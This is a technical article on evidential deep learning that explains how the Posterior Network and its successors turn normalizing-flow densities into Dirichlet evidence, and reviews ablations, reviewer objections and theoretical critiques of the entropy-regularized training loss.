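A density over raw pixels would not depend on an encoder, but it would take a lot of computation. A flow's input and output have the same number of dimensions, so a flow for CIFAR-10 images must handle 3,072 dimensions throughout. Papamakarios and colleagues give the example of Glow, an image-generating flow that used as many as 320 steps spread over 40 graphics processors.

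Densities fitted to raw pixels can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which Glow could not distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. They expect a low-dimensional latent space to work better because training for classification fills it with features relevant to the task. They also use the labels to fit a separate density to each class. The disadvantage of using a latent space is that information the encoder discards cannot affect the evidence.

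They found that a latent space generally needs no more dimensions than there are classes, since each class can then have its own direction. On four data sets they compared 2, 6, 10 and 32 dimensions, and performance dropped at 32. One reason may be that the peak of a standard Gaussian density falls from 0.40 in one dimension to 0.004 in six and less than 10⁻¹² in 32. Before training, a class with 5,000 examples could thus have evidence of up to 20 in six dimensions but practically none in 32. The 2023 experiments with the Natural Posterior Network used 64 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a more flexible flow. In those experiments, more dimensions tended to improve accuracy, but too many made training numerically unstable and detection worse.

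### Batch normalization and joint training

A batch normalization layer sits between the encoder and the flows. During training it shifts and rescales each coordinate of the code to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across a batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. Charpentier and colleagues report that this layer makes training more stable because it helps place the codes where the flows have noticeable density.

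The position matters because the loss depends on the density only through α_c = 1 + N_c · p(z | c). If the density is almost zero, small changes to the encoder or the flow hardly affect α_c, so the gradient almost vanishes and the network learns very little from the example. ReLU evidential heads have the same problem with training images that receive zero evidence.

Consider a class with 5,000 examples, six latent dimensions and a flow whose density is still a standard Gaussian. If each coordinate of the latent codes has a standard deviation of 1, a typical code is about 2.4 units from the origin and gets evidence of about 1. If the standard deviation is 10, a typical code gets evidence of about 10⁻¹²⁹, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. After training, the layer uses fixed averages from the training data, so it does not move the code of an unfamiliar input towards the centre.

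The Posterior Network trains its encoder and flows together. The gradient passes through the densities into the encoder, which learns to place each code where the density of its own class is high and the other densities are low. The loss is the expected cross-entropy under the Dirichlet distribution, with a small bonus for entropy. Sequential training instead trains the encoder as an ordinary classifier, then freezes it and fits the flows to its codes. This method can add an uncertainty estimate to an existing network.

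### What happens without each part

Charpentier and colleagues tested the components on Sensorless Drive, a dataset with 49 measurements per example and 11 classes. They left two classes out of training and used them as OOD data. One variant had no flow, another replaced the Bayesian loss with ordinary cross-entropy, and two used sequential training. The Brier score in the table is the average distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better. The last column uses the total evidence as the score. The AUC-PR values are useful mainly for comparing the rows.

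| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | AUC-PR for OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network with radial flows | 98.0% | 5.5 | 88.7% |
| No flow | 55.4% | 64.4 | 31.2% |
| No Bayesian loss | 96.6% | 8.9 | 82.6% |
| Sequential, with batch normalization | 98.4% | 5.4 | 71.8% |
| Sequential, without batch normalization | 15.1% | 89.9 | 56.7% |

The variant without the flow was the worst at detection, and Charpentier and colleagues conclude that a normalized density is important for telling familiar data from unfamiliar data. The comparison doesn't isolate the flow's effect on detection, because this variant also classified poorly, with an accuracy of only 55%. A reviewer of the paper asked how the authors had run the test without a flow.

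Segment, a smaller data set for classifying patches of outdoor images, gives a fairer comparison. The variant without a flow still reached 93.1% accuracy, against 96.5% for the complete network, but its AUC-PR for detection was only 35.5%, against 98.1%. The flow therefore seems to matter for detection even when the network classifies well without it.

The Bayesian loss has a smaller effect. On Sensorless Drive, cross-entropy lowered the AUC-PR by six percentage points, and on Segment by two.

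Sequential training without batch normalization failed almost completely. On Segment, with one class removed and six remaining, the accuracy was 18.9% and the Brier score was 91.29. Giving each class a probability of 1/6 produces the same Brier score, 100 × √(5/6). The network evidently returned the flat prior for nearly every input, as expected if the codes lay where the flows had no density.

With batch normalization, sequential training was as accurate as joint training on Sensorless Drive but worse at detection. On Segment it was less accurate, at 93.9%, but better at detection, with an AUC-PR of 99.9%. These two small data sets don't settle which procedure is better for detection. In the 2023 study of the Natural Posterior Network, joint training did better on most measures when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data. The study's standard procedure combines the two approaches, first training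 the encoder alone with cross-entropy and later training the encoder and the head together with separate learning rates. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the head's learning rate is 500 times the encoder's.

### Objections from the reviewers

The paper by Charpentier and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS 2020, which publishes its reviews. All four reviewers liked the idea, and one called it "really clever" to scale each class's density by the number of training examples. The most fundamental objection was that the encoder may map several inputs to the same latent code, as with the shoe that has the code of a 7. The reviewer who raised this suggested that the evidence might indicate only whether the network knows how to classify the input, not whether the input is anomalous. But the evidence can be misleading about that too, since the network would have plenty of it for labelling the shoe a 7.

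The same reviewer asked whether a model for ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, would need 1,000 flows. It would in the original design. At 80 parameters each, the flows would take little memory, but the network would have to evaluate all of them for every input. No data set in the paper has more than 11 classes, so the experiments don't show how well the method scales to many classes. The Natural Posterior Network avoids the problem by using one density for all classes.

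Other criticisms concern the experiments. With a VGG16 encoder, the Posterior Network reached about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The reviewer expected 92 to 93% from this architecture and suspected a training problem. Part of the gap arose because the authors trained on only 60% of the images. With a larger training set, accuracy rose to 90.1%, compared with 91.3% for an ensemble. The reviewer also considered house numbers an easy OOD test for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and asked for more varied OOD data. Another reviewer objected that most of the Prior Networks in the comparison had been trained with only random noise as OOD data and performed much worse than in their original papers.

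The meta-reviewer of the paper by Charpentier and colleagues asked for a more open discussion of the limits of combining encoders with flows, including how the method scales with the number of classes. The meta-reviewer also asked them to claim less novelty for the loss, which is equivalent to a standard variational inference objective with a uniform prior.

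## How do later models change the density and the evidence?

The Natural Posterior Network has one density for all classes instead of one per class. The density determines only how much evidence an input gets, and a separate layer makes the prediction. This lets the same design predict numbers and counts as well as classes, but the evidence an input gets no longer depends on the number of training examples. Other models fit the density after training, spread evidence through a graph, or combine the predictions of several Posterior Networks.

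### One density and a separate prediction

In the Natural Posterior Network of Charpentier and colleagues, an encoder again turns the input into a latent code z with H numbers. A normalizing flow then computes the density p(z), and the evidence is

n = B · p(z),

where B is the certainty budget. A single linear layer, the decoder, turns the same code into a prediction. For classification, softmax converts its output into class probabilities q₁, …, q_K. With one pseudo-count per class as the prior, the Dirichlet parameters are

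α_c = 1 + n · q_c.

If every part were exact, the Posterior Network would give the same result as the Natural Posterior Network. Its evidence for class c would be N · p(z) · P(c | z), which matches the Natural Posterior Network's formula when B = N and q_c = P(c | z). However, errors in the Posterior Network's class densities distort both the class probabilities and the evidence. After training, a poor density in the Natural Posterior Network changes only how far the prediction moves towards the prior.

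However, the single flow has to describe the codes of all classes at once, and these usually form separate clusters. Charpentier and colleagues tried radial flows with 8 or 16 layers, compared with six in the original Posterior Network. They also tried masked autoregressive flows, a more flexible type that transforms each coordinate based on the coordinates before it. On most data sets they trained the flow alone first, then all parts together, then the flow alone again.

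The Natural Posterior Network and the Posterior Network were equally accurate on CIFAR-10, at about 88%. For a batch of 4,096 images, the Natural Posterior Network took 76 milliseconds and the Posterior Network, which has ten flows, took 89, compared with 62 for a network without a flow. The difference between the two designs should grow with the number of classes.

### Numbers and counts as targets

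The design works for any target distribution in the exponential family. These are distributions of the form

p(y | θ) = h(y) · exp(θ · u(y) − A(θ)),

where θ holds the parameters, h and A are fixed functions, and u(y) lists the quantities to average when estimating θ from data. For a normal distribution these are y and y², because their averages determine the mean and variance.

The decoder predicts these averages, which form a vector χ. The network then combines χ with prior averages χ₀, which count as n₀ observations:

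χ_post = (n₀ · χ₀ + n · χ) / (n₀ + n).

This generalizes the Posterior Network's weighted average. The total evidence is n₀ + n. Charpentier and colleagues chose the following priors.

| Target | Quantities to average | Prior averages | Weight of the prior | Distribution over the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | one indicator (0 or 1) per class | 1/K each | K observations | Dirichlet |
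| Real number (normal) | y and y² | 0 and 100 | 1 observation | normal-inverse-gamma |
| Count (Poisson) | y | 1 | 1 observation | gamma |

For real-valued targets, they first rescale the training targets to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prior has a standard deviation of 10, ten times that of the rescaled targets. If the decoder predicts a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its predicted averages are 1 for y and 1.25 for y². The combined prediction then depends on the evidence as follows.

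| Evidence n | Average of y | Average of y² | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.59 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Even with evidence of 99, the standard deviation of y is more than twice the decoder's value, because the single prior observation adds 100 to the sum of squares. The mean is also uncertain. Its variance is v/(n_post − 2), where v is the variance of y in the combined prediction and n_post = n₀ + n must exceed 2. With evidence of 99, the mean has a standard deviation of only 0.11.

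The prior for counts is less cautious. Charpentier and colleagues tested the model on hourly bike rentals, where its typical error was about 50 rentals, so counts are often large. If the decoder predicts 200 rentals with evidence of 9, the combined mean is 180.1. With no evidence, the mean is 1 and the model assigns 99.9% probability to fewer than ten rentals. This prior therefore produces a confident forecast of very few rentals, although Charpentier and colleagues describe their priors as having high entropy. A user would have to check the evidence to see that the data don't support the forecast.

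### Regression without a density

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, designed a regression model that outputs its evidence directly. As Ulmer and colleagues point out, it uses the same normal-inverse-gamma distribution as the Natural Posterior Network. The network outputs four numbers for each input, which we can call γ, ν, a and b:

- γ is the prediction;
- b/(a − 1) is the expected variance of the noise, the aleatoric part;
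- b/(ν(a − 1)) is the variance of the mean, the epistemic part.

Amini and colleagues define the total evidence in deep evidential regression as 2ν + a, where ν and a vary independently and no density limits them. In the Natural Posterior Network, ν and 2a both equal the observation count n, which depends on the density.

The training loss is lower when the network gives the true target a higher probability, and it includes a penalty equal to the prediction error times the total evidence, |y − γ| · (2ν + a). The penalty applies only to training examples, so it doesn't constrain the evidence elsewhere. The network computes ν, a − 1 and b with softplus, so in a ReLU network each eventually grows linearly, shrinks towards zero or stays constant as the input is scaled up. If all three grow, the epistemic variance b/(ν(a − 1)) falls towards zero, just as the vacuity of a plain evidential classifier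 does.

Amini and colleagues trained the model on y = x³ plus noise, with x between −4 and 4, and tested it between −6 and 6. The uncertainty grew outside the training range, but the test covered only a short distance beyond the data in one dimension. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites an analysis by Meinert and colleagues, who found that the optimum of the loss is a degenerate distribution. They suspect that the method's good results come from how the optimization proceeds in practice.

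### Adding up the evidence of several models

Charpentier and colleagues also combine several Natural Posterior Networks into an ensemble. An ordinary ensemble gives each member's prediction the same weight. Here, the weight of each member is its evidence for the input:

χ_post = (n₀ · χ₀ + n₁ · χ₁ + … + n_M · χ_M) / (n₀ + n₁ + … + n_M).

If all members have almost no evidence, the ensemble returns the prior. If one member has evidence of 90 and four others have 1 each, the first accounts for 96% of the members' combined weight. This helps if only that member has learned features suited to the input, but it does harm if the member's evidence is mistakenly high, because the other four can hardly correct it.

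The sum also counts the same data several times, because the ensemble members share one training set. If five members each have evidence of 20 for an input in a ten-class problem, vacuity falls from 10/30 (0.33) for one member to 10/110 (0.09) for the ensemble, without any new observations. In tests on CIFAR-10, the ensemble raised accuracy from 87.9% to 89.2%.

### How the evidence depends on the latent space

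The Posterior Network's evidence is the number of training examples per unit of volume around a code. The share of the data in one unit of volume depends on the number of latent dimensions and the scale of the codes.

Suppose 50,000 training examples have H-dimensional codes that follow a standard Gaussian. The density is (2π)^(−H/2) at the peak and (4π)^(−H/2) on average over the codes. Charpentier and colleagues therefore also considered a budget of (4π)^(H/2), which makes the average evidence exactly 1 for any H. The table compares this budget with the Posterior Network's budget of N.

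| Latent dimensions H | Peak evidence, budget N | Average evidence, budget N | Peak evidence, budget (4π)^(H/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,270 | 320 | 4 |
| 8 | 32 | 2 | 16 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.00008 | 256 |
| 32 | 0.000000008 | about 10⁻¹³ | 65,536 |

In 16 dimensions, the peak density is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. With 50,000 training examples and a budget of N, even an input at this peak would get evidence of only 0.02. With a budget of (4π)^(H/2), the same input gets 2^(H/2), or 256.

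Charpentier and colleagues chose by trial among the budgets e^(H/2), e^H and (4π)^(H/2). At the peak of a standard Gaussian in 16 dimensions (H = 16), these budgets give evidence of 0.001, 3.7 and 256. With ten classes, the vacuity there would be 0.9999, 0.73 and 0.04. They found training more stable with budgets that grow with H than with a budget of 1 or N.

The scale of the codes matters just as much, because multiplying every code by s multiplies the density at each code by s^(−H). In 16 dimensions (H = 16), doubling every code divides the evidence by 65,536. Dividing the decoder's weights by s offsets the scaling, so the class probabilities stay the same.

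Trained networks appear to use this freedom. With a budget of 1 and 16 latent dimensions, a Natural Posterior Network reached 99.5% accuracy on MNIST with a Brier score of 1.5. A Brier score that low requires predictions far from the flat prior, so the evidence for typical digits must have been at least in the hundreds. Codes from a standard Gaussian would have average evidence of about 10⁻⁹, but shrinking them by a factor of 5.5 would raise the average to about 1,000. In four dimensions, reaching 1,000 would require shrinking the codes by a factor of 20. This may be why networks with four dimensions and a budget of 1 reached only 62 to 81% accuracy.

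Evidence of 20 therefore doesn't mean that the training set contains 20 similar examples. Within one trained model, the ratio of two inputs' evidence still equals the ratio of their densities. Multiplying all evidence by a constant doesn't change the ranking of inputs or the AUROC of the evidence score, but it does change the vacuity and the mean prediction, because both depend on the size of the evidence relative to a fixed prior.

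When the budget depends only on H, more training data raises the evidence only if it changes the density. The Natural Posterior Network's evidence is therefore better understood as a measure of how typical an input is, on a scale set by the budget and training.

### A density fitted after training

Yoon and Kim's density-aware evidential deep learning uses a density whose scale doesn't affect the result. It starts from a plain evidential network with exponential outputs, trained without a density, and adds spectral normalization, which rescales the weight matrices to limit how far each layer can stretch distances. Small changes to the input then can't cause very large changes in the features, so a simple density model can work well.

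After training, Yoon and Kim fit one Gaussian to the features of each class, using the class's mean and covariance. This requires no gradient steps. The overall density p(z) is the sum of these Gaussians, each multiplied by the class's share of the training data. They then rescale the logarithm of the density:

r = (log p(z) − d_min) / (d_max − d_min),

where d_min and d_max are the lowest and highest log-densities among the training examples. Values of r below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. If ℓ_c is the logit for class c, the Dirichlet parameters are

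α_c = exp(r · ℓ_c).

Multiplying all features by a constant s and refitting the Gaussians adds −H log s to every log-density. This term cancels in both differences, so r stays the same. The evidence still isn't a count of observations, since its size depends on the logits, and it has no fixed total.

Consider ten classes, with a logit of 10 for one class and 0 for the others. As r falls, the prediction becomes less certain.

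| Rescaled log-density r | Largest parameter | Mean probability of its class | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 |

If an input has a lower density than every training example, r = 0 and every Dirichlet parameter is exactly 1, whatever the logits are. The input therefore gets the flat Dirichlet distribution, which the Posterior Network only approaches as the density falls.

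The sharp cutoff can give new familiar inputs a flat prediction. If their densities had the same distribution as those of the N training examples, about one in N + 1 would fall below the cutoff. The true share may be higher, because networks often fit training examples more closely than new ones. All inputs below the cutoff also get the same score, so the model can't rank them.

The cutoff also depends on a single training example. Suppose the training log-densities run from −50 to 0. A new input with a log-density of −60 gets r = 0. If the training set also contained one corrupted image with a log-density of −500, the same input would get r = 0.88 and a fairly confident prediction.

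Yoon and Kim also drop the usual pseudo-count of 1 per class. They argue that it makes predictions too cautious, because with three classes and evidence of (1, 0, 0), the first class gets a mean probability of only 50%. Without the pseudo-count, negative logits produce parameters below 1, so the vacuity can exceed 1.

The density needs no training, but the method can't be added to an ordinary classifier because the network needs spectral normalization and an evidential loss. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) converts an existing classifier into an evidential one without retraining it. A small trained module uses the output of the classifier's last hidden layer to rescale the logits separately for each input. This scaling is learned without a density, so it isn't guaranteed to reduce the evidence for unfamiliar inputs. Chun and colleagues left out a loss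 term for such inputs because it would have required OOD data or a separate density model.

### Evidence that spreads through a graph

Many data sets have links between examples, such as citations between scientific papers. In a graph, the examples are nodes and the links are edges. *Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) first computes evidence for each node from its own features, such as the words in a paper. It uses an encoder and one radial flow per class, as in the Posterior Network, with a budget that grows with the latent dimension.

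It then spreads the evidence along the edges. If β_c(u) is node u's own evidence for class c, node v receives

Σ_u Π_vu · β_c(u).

The weights Π_vu come from Personalized PageRank. A random walk starts at node v and follows edges at random, with a fixed chance at each step of jumping back to v. Π_vu is the long-run share of time the walk spends at node u. The weights for each v add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average. If a node has no evidence of its own, gives 70% of its weight to nodes that each have evidence of 40, and keeps the rest, it ends up with evidence of 28.

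Evidence from linked nodes helps when a node's own features are corrupted. Stadler and colleagues replaced the features of some papers in a citation network with random noise. The Graph Posterior Network assigns almost no evidence to such features, so its class prediction depends on the papers linked to the altered one. It classified 82% of the altered papers correctly, compared with 17 to 21% for four other graph models.

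The averaging can also hide an unusual node, because a paper full of noise still gets a lot of evidence if the papers around it are typical. The model therefore keeps each node's evidence from before the spreading as a second score. In the original citation network, the papers with the least evidence before spreading had short, odd abstracts, such as the text of a report's cover page. Of the 100 papers with the least evidence after spreading, 78 lay outside the network's largest connected part. The method assumes that linked nodes tend to be alike, and Stadler and colleagues don't claim that it works on graphs where neighbours usually differ.

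### Sets of predictions

Two classifiers from December 2025 build on the Posterior Network's predictions. The credal classifier in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* trains several Posterior Networks that differ, for example, in their activation functions. All weighted averages of their predictions form a credal set, which is a set of plausible probability vectors. The lowest entropy in the set measures aleatoric uncertainty, the highest measures total uncertainty, and the difference between them measures epistemic uncertainty.

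The classifier returns the smallest group of labels whose probability reaches a chosen level, such as 90%, under every prediction in the set. It returns no labels if the total uncertainty is too close to its maximum.

The set includes only the mean predictions, not the amounts of evidence behind them. Suppose all the networks assign almost no evidence to an image of a shoe. Each then predicts nearly equal probabilities for all classes, so the networks agree. The difference between the highest and lowest entropy is close to zero, and the classifier attributes almost all the uncertainty to the aleatoric part, even though the cause is a lack of data. It would still be right to decline to choose a label.

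The interval classifier needs only one Posterior Network to make predictions. It forms ranges by multiplying each predicted probability by any factor from 1 to 1 + d, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. With d = 1, a two-class prediction of 50% becomes a range from 33% to 67%, and a prediction of 95% becomes a range from 90% to 97%. Calibration chooses a single value of d for all inputs by comparing the ranges with a larger reference model's predictions on separate data. This limits, on average, how far the classifier underestimates the risks that the reference model assigns to decisions, so the classifier's reliability depends on that model.

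### Comparison of the models

The table uses K for the number of classes and M for the number of networks in an ensemble or credal classifier.

| Model | Density | Number of densities | Evidence or Dirichlet parameters | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | flow for each class | K | N_c · p(z \| c) | encoder and flows, usually together |
| Natural Posterior Network | flow for all classes | 1 | B · p(z) | encoder, decoder and flow together |
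| Ensemble of Natural Posterior Networks | one flow per network | M | sum of the networks' evidence | M networks |
| Deep evidential regression | none | 0 | 2ν + a | whole network, with an evidential loss |
| Density-aware evidential deep learning | Gaussian for each class | K | α_c = exp(r · ℓ_c) | whole network; Gaussians fitted afterwards |
| Evidential Transformation Network | none | 0 | computed from rescaled logits | small added module only |
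| Graph Posterior Network | flow for each class | K | weighted average of nodes' evidence | encoder and flows together |
| Credal classifier | flow for each class in each network | M · K | N_c · p(z \| c) in each network | M Posterior Networks |
| Interval classifier | flow for each class | K | N_c · p(z \| c), then a range of width d | one Posterior Network, plus a reference model to set d |

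## Does the training loss teach a model how much it knows?

The Posterior Network's training loss does not teach it how much data supports a prediction. If the network could assign evidence freely to each input, the loss would be lowest when every input had the same total, set by a constant in the loss rather than by the data. In a density-based head, differences in evidence come from the certainty budget.

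### The loss and its closed form

For a training example with label y, the loss of Charpentier and colleagues is

L = E[−log p_y] − λ · H(Dir(α)).

The first term is the expected cross-entropy, averaged over probability vectors p drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. The second is a bonus for the entropy H of that distribution, with a weight λ. Both terms have exact formulas, so training needs no random sampling:

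E[−log p_y] = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y),

H(Dir(α)) = log B(α) + (S − K) · ψ(S) − Σ (α_k − 1) · ψ(α_k).

Here S is again the sum of the parameters, K is the number of classes, and B(α) is the constant in the Dirichlet density. The digamma function ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and ψ(x) is close to log x for large x. If the parameters are whole numbers, ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) is the sum of 1/j for j from α_y to S − 1.

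For a fair coin, the expected cross-entropy is 1 under Dir(1,1), 0.746 under Dir(5,5) and 0.698 under Dir(50,50), whichever way the coin lands. It approaches log 2, or 0.693, as the counts grow. The ordinary cross-entropy of the mean prediction is 0.693 for all three, so adding evidence lowers only the expected cross-entropy.

Only the entropy bonus limits the evidence. Charpentier and colleagues found that the bonus's weight, λ, made little difference to their results, and they set it to 10⁻⁵.

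### The best distribution for one input

Suppose one input occurs many times in the training data, and its label is class k with true probability η_k. Let Q be any distribution over probability vectors. The average loss is

E[−Σ η_k log p_k] − λ · H(Q).

The entropy of Q is the expected value of −log Q(p), so we can combine the two terms:

λ · E[log Q(p) − Σ (η_k/λ) · log p_k].

The sum in this expression is the logarithm of p₁^(η₁/λ) · … · p_K^(η_K/λ). Apart from a constant, that product is the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + η_k/λ. The average loss is therefore λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to this Dirichlet distribution, plus a term that does not depend on Q. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the best parameters are

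α_k = 1 + η_k/λ.

The true probabilities add up to 1, so the total evidence is 1/λ. At the published λ of 10⁻⁵, this is 100,000, twice the number of training images in CIFAR-10. An input that occurs once has the same optimal total evidence as one that occurs a million times. At λ = 0 there is no best Dirichlet distribution, because the loss keeps falling as the distribution shrinks towards a point.

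The table shows the optimum for two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time.

| λ | Total evidence | Vacuity | Fair coin: standard deviation | Biased coin: mean chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 89% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0016 | 90% |

Both kinds of uncertainty depend on λ. A large λ makes the distribution wide and pulls the mean prediction for the biased coin towards 50%, although the coin's true probabilities have not changed.

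Ordinary Bayesian updating from a flat prior gives total evidence of N after N tosses. The loss would match this if λ were 1/N. With a fixed λ, more data can widen the distribution. At λ = 0.1, the optimum after one toss of heads is Dir(11,1), with a standard deviation of 0.08. After many tosses of a fair coin, the optimum is close to Dir(6,6), with a standard deviation of 0.14. The total evidence is 10 in both cases, but the first distribution is narrower because its mean is closer to certainty.

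### Can a better loss fix this?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proposed two conditions for a suitable loss. As observations accumulate, the expected uncertainty of the distribution that minimizes the loss should fall, and in the limit that distribution should shrink to a point at the true probabilities. They studied coin tosses, where the same input recurs. They proved that without an entropy bonus, a point distribution always minimizes an averaged convex loss such as cross-entropy or squared error, so the model would report complete certainty after one toss.

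Two further theorems state that, for losses with the bonus, a λ that is too large violates the second condition and one that is too small violates the first. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, a 2024 paper by Shen, Ryu and colleagues, found an error in both proofs, which set the entropy of a point distribution to zero when it is minus infinity. The formula α_k = 1 + η_k/λ shows that the distribution never shrinks to a point for any positive λ, so the second condition always fails. The proof for small λ also fails, because it relies on the optimum being a point. But the first condition still fails if uncertainty is measured by variance, since the expected variance rises with the number of tosses.

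The simulations of Bengs and colleagues test a slightly different loss from the Posterior Network's. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the average entropy of the best distribution fell from 6.5 bits with 100 tosses to 1.6 bits with 100,000. It was 4.87 bits both with 1,000 tosses and λ = 0.1 and with 100,000 tosses and λ = 10, so it appears to depend on the number of tosses divided by λ. One would expect this if the bonus counted once for the whole data set, but the Posterior Network's loss counts it once for every example.

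This difference explains why more data doesn't help. In ordinary Bayesian inference, many observations share one prior and eventually outweigh it. Here every example has its own copy of the prior, so the balance between data and prior stays the same. Bengs and colleagues consider making λ smaller as the data set grows, but point out that the designer would then be setting the uncertainty, rather than the model learning it.

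Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any other loss could work. They start from strictly proper scoring rules, which are losses whose expected value is lowest only for an honest report. Cross-entropy has this property for ordinary probabilities, so a forecaster who believes a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads gets the lowest expected loss by reporting 70%. They extend the definition to reports that are distributions over probabilities, where the loss still compares each report with a single observed label.

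No such loss can be strictly proper, because the expected loss on a single label depends only on the mean of a belief, not on its spread. Suppose Ann's belief about a coin is Dir(1,1) and Ben's is Dir(50,50). Both give heads a probability of 50%, so any given report has the same expected loss for both of them. If Dir(1,1) were the only best report for Ann, it would also be the only best report for Ben, and he would do better by reporting less knowledge than he has.

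Theorem 5.1 of the 2023 paper makes the stronger claim that two broad kinds of loss are not even weakly proper. A loss is weakly proper if an honest report always has the lowest expected loss, even if other reports tie with it. The first kind consists of continuous losses that are lower whenever the mean probability of the observed label is higher. The claim is too strong for this kind. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction is such a loss, and it is weakly proper. However, every report with the same mean as the honest one ties with it, so this loss still gives a model no reason to report its uncertainty honestly. The second kind includes losses that favour flatter distributions, and Bengs and colleagues cite the Posterior Network's loss as an example.

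### Comparing the model with retrained networks

The coin results compare a model with an ideal Bayesian learner. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different standard, called the reference distribution. This is the distribution of predictions for an input x that we would get by drawing many new training sets of the same size from the same source and training an ordinary network on each. A faithful evidential model would output a similar distribution after training on only one of these sets.

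They tested this in a simulation with one input and two classes. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the true probability of the positive class varied between 50% and 90%. They approximated the reference distribution by training on 100 separate data sets. They then trained evidential networks with the same hidden layers on data sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

Without an entropy bonus, the networks trained to minimize expected cross-entropy had very narrow distributions at every sample size. Their parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as one would expect if the loss has no finite minimum. With an entropy bonus (λ = 0.01), the distributions were wider but still differed substantially from the reference, especially between 0.5 and 1, which contained no training data. The mismatch remained for all the λ values tried, from 0 to 0.5.

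Jürgens and colleagues describe the bonus as setting an uncertainty budget, meaning the total uncertainty over the training points. They also prove that for every data source there is some λ and some input for which the evidential model differs from the reference. This result is weak because a well-chosen λ could still bring the model close to the reference. The simulation is better evidence that tuning λ doesn't solve the problem, though it covers only one small example.

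The reference distribution is also not the right target for every purpose. It measures how much predictions vary because the training data are limited, and it depends on the type of network. Far from the data, retrained ReLU networks can all make similar, overconfident predictions. A model that returned to a flat prior there would differ from the reference but be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

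### Experiments with more data and different losses

Shen and colleagues proved the formula for the optimum in a more general form, which also covers regression and counts. They showed that several published losses are equivalent, including those of the Posterior Network, the Natural Posterior Network and, without its extra term for OOD data, a later version of the Prior Network. Charpentier and colleagues had criticized Prior Networks for needing arbitrary target parameters, but their own loss also has a target, set indirectly by λ. At λ = 10⁻⁵, this target is about 100 times the original Prior Network's target for MNIST.

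Shen and colleagues then trained evidential models on increasing amounts of data. They measured epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, which is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. Accuracy on held-out data rose with the size of the training set, but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. When they kept the data fixed and varied λ, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed.

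They also varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and measured OOD detection on four other image sets. Smaller values always gave a higher average AUROC. By the formula, lowering λ over this range raises the target evidence for familiar images from 10 to 10,000. A model can therefore score well on OOD detection even when its evidence values are far higher than its data could support.

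In another experiment, they replaced the Bayesian loss with a squared error between the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters and fixed targets. OOD detection on images was about as good as before. This agrees with Charpentier and colleagues' tests on motor measurements, where removing the flow did much more harm than replacing the Bayesian loss. The choice of loss seems to matter less than the large target and the structure of the head.

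### What changes when the evidence comes from a density

The formula for the optimum assumes that a network can give each input any amount of evidence, but a density-based head's evidence must add up to a fixed total over the latent space. With 50,000 training examples, a Posterior Network can assign evidence of 100,000 to a region with a volume of at most 0.5, and if the region is that large, it must assign none everywhere else.

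Suppose first that the encoder is fixed and that the densities can take any shape. There are two classes that don't overlap, so an example gets evidence β for its own class and none for the other. Its expected cross-entropy is then

ψ(2 + β) − ψ(1 + β) = 1/(1 + β).

At β = 100, raising the evidence by one lowers this loss by about 0.0001, about a thousand times as much as it lowers the entropy bonus at λ = 10⁻⁵. The two effects are equal only at β = 100,000. Below that, the loss favours more evidence at every training example, but the budget is limited, so raising the evidence at one example leaves less for the others.

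The outcome of this competition is not the true density. Suppose a class has 1,000 training examples, of which 900 lie in region A and 100 in region B, and each region has a volume of 1. A density fitted by maximum likelihood would give evidence of 900 in A and 100 in B, which matches the counts. The average loss, ignoring the tiny bonus, is

0.9/(1 + β_A) + 0.1/(1 + β_B), with β_A + β_B = 1,000.

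The loss is lowest when (1 + β_A)/(1 + β_B) equals the square root of 900/100, which is 3. The evidence is then about 750 in A and 250 in B. In general, 1 + β is proportional to the square root of the density of the training codes, except that β is zero where that density is too low. The two regions are in the correct order, but even with a perfectly flexible flow, minimizing the loss makes the difference between common and rare codes too small.

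In joint training the encoder can also move the codes, so the loss can get closer to its unconstrained optimum. For a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 images, evidence of 100,000 requires a density of 20. A flexible enough encoder could reach that density by spreading the class's codes evenly over a volume of 0.05, which in six dimensions is a cube with sides of 0.61. It could do the same for every class, using a separate cube for each. Batch normalization doesn't prevent this, because it ends with a learned scale.

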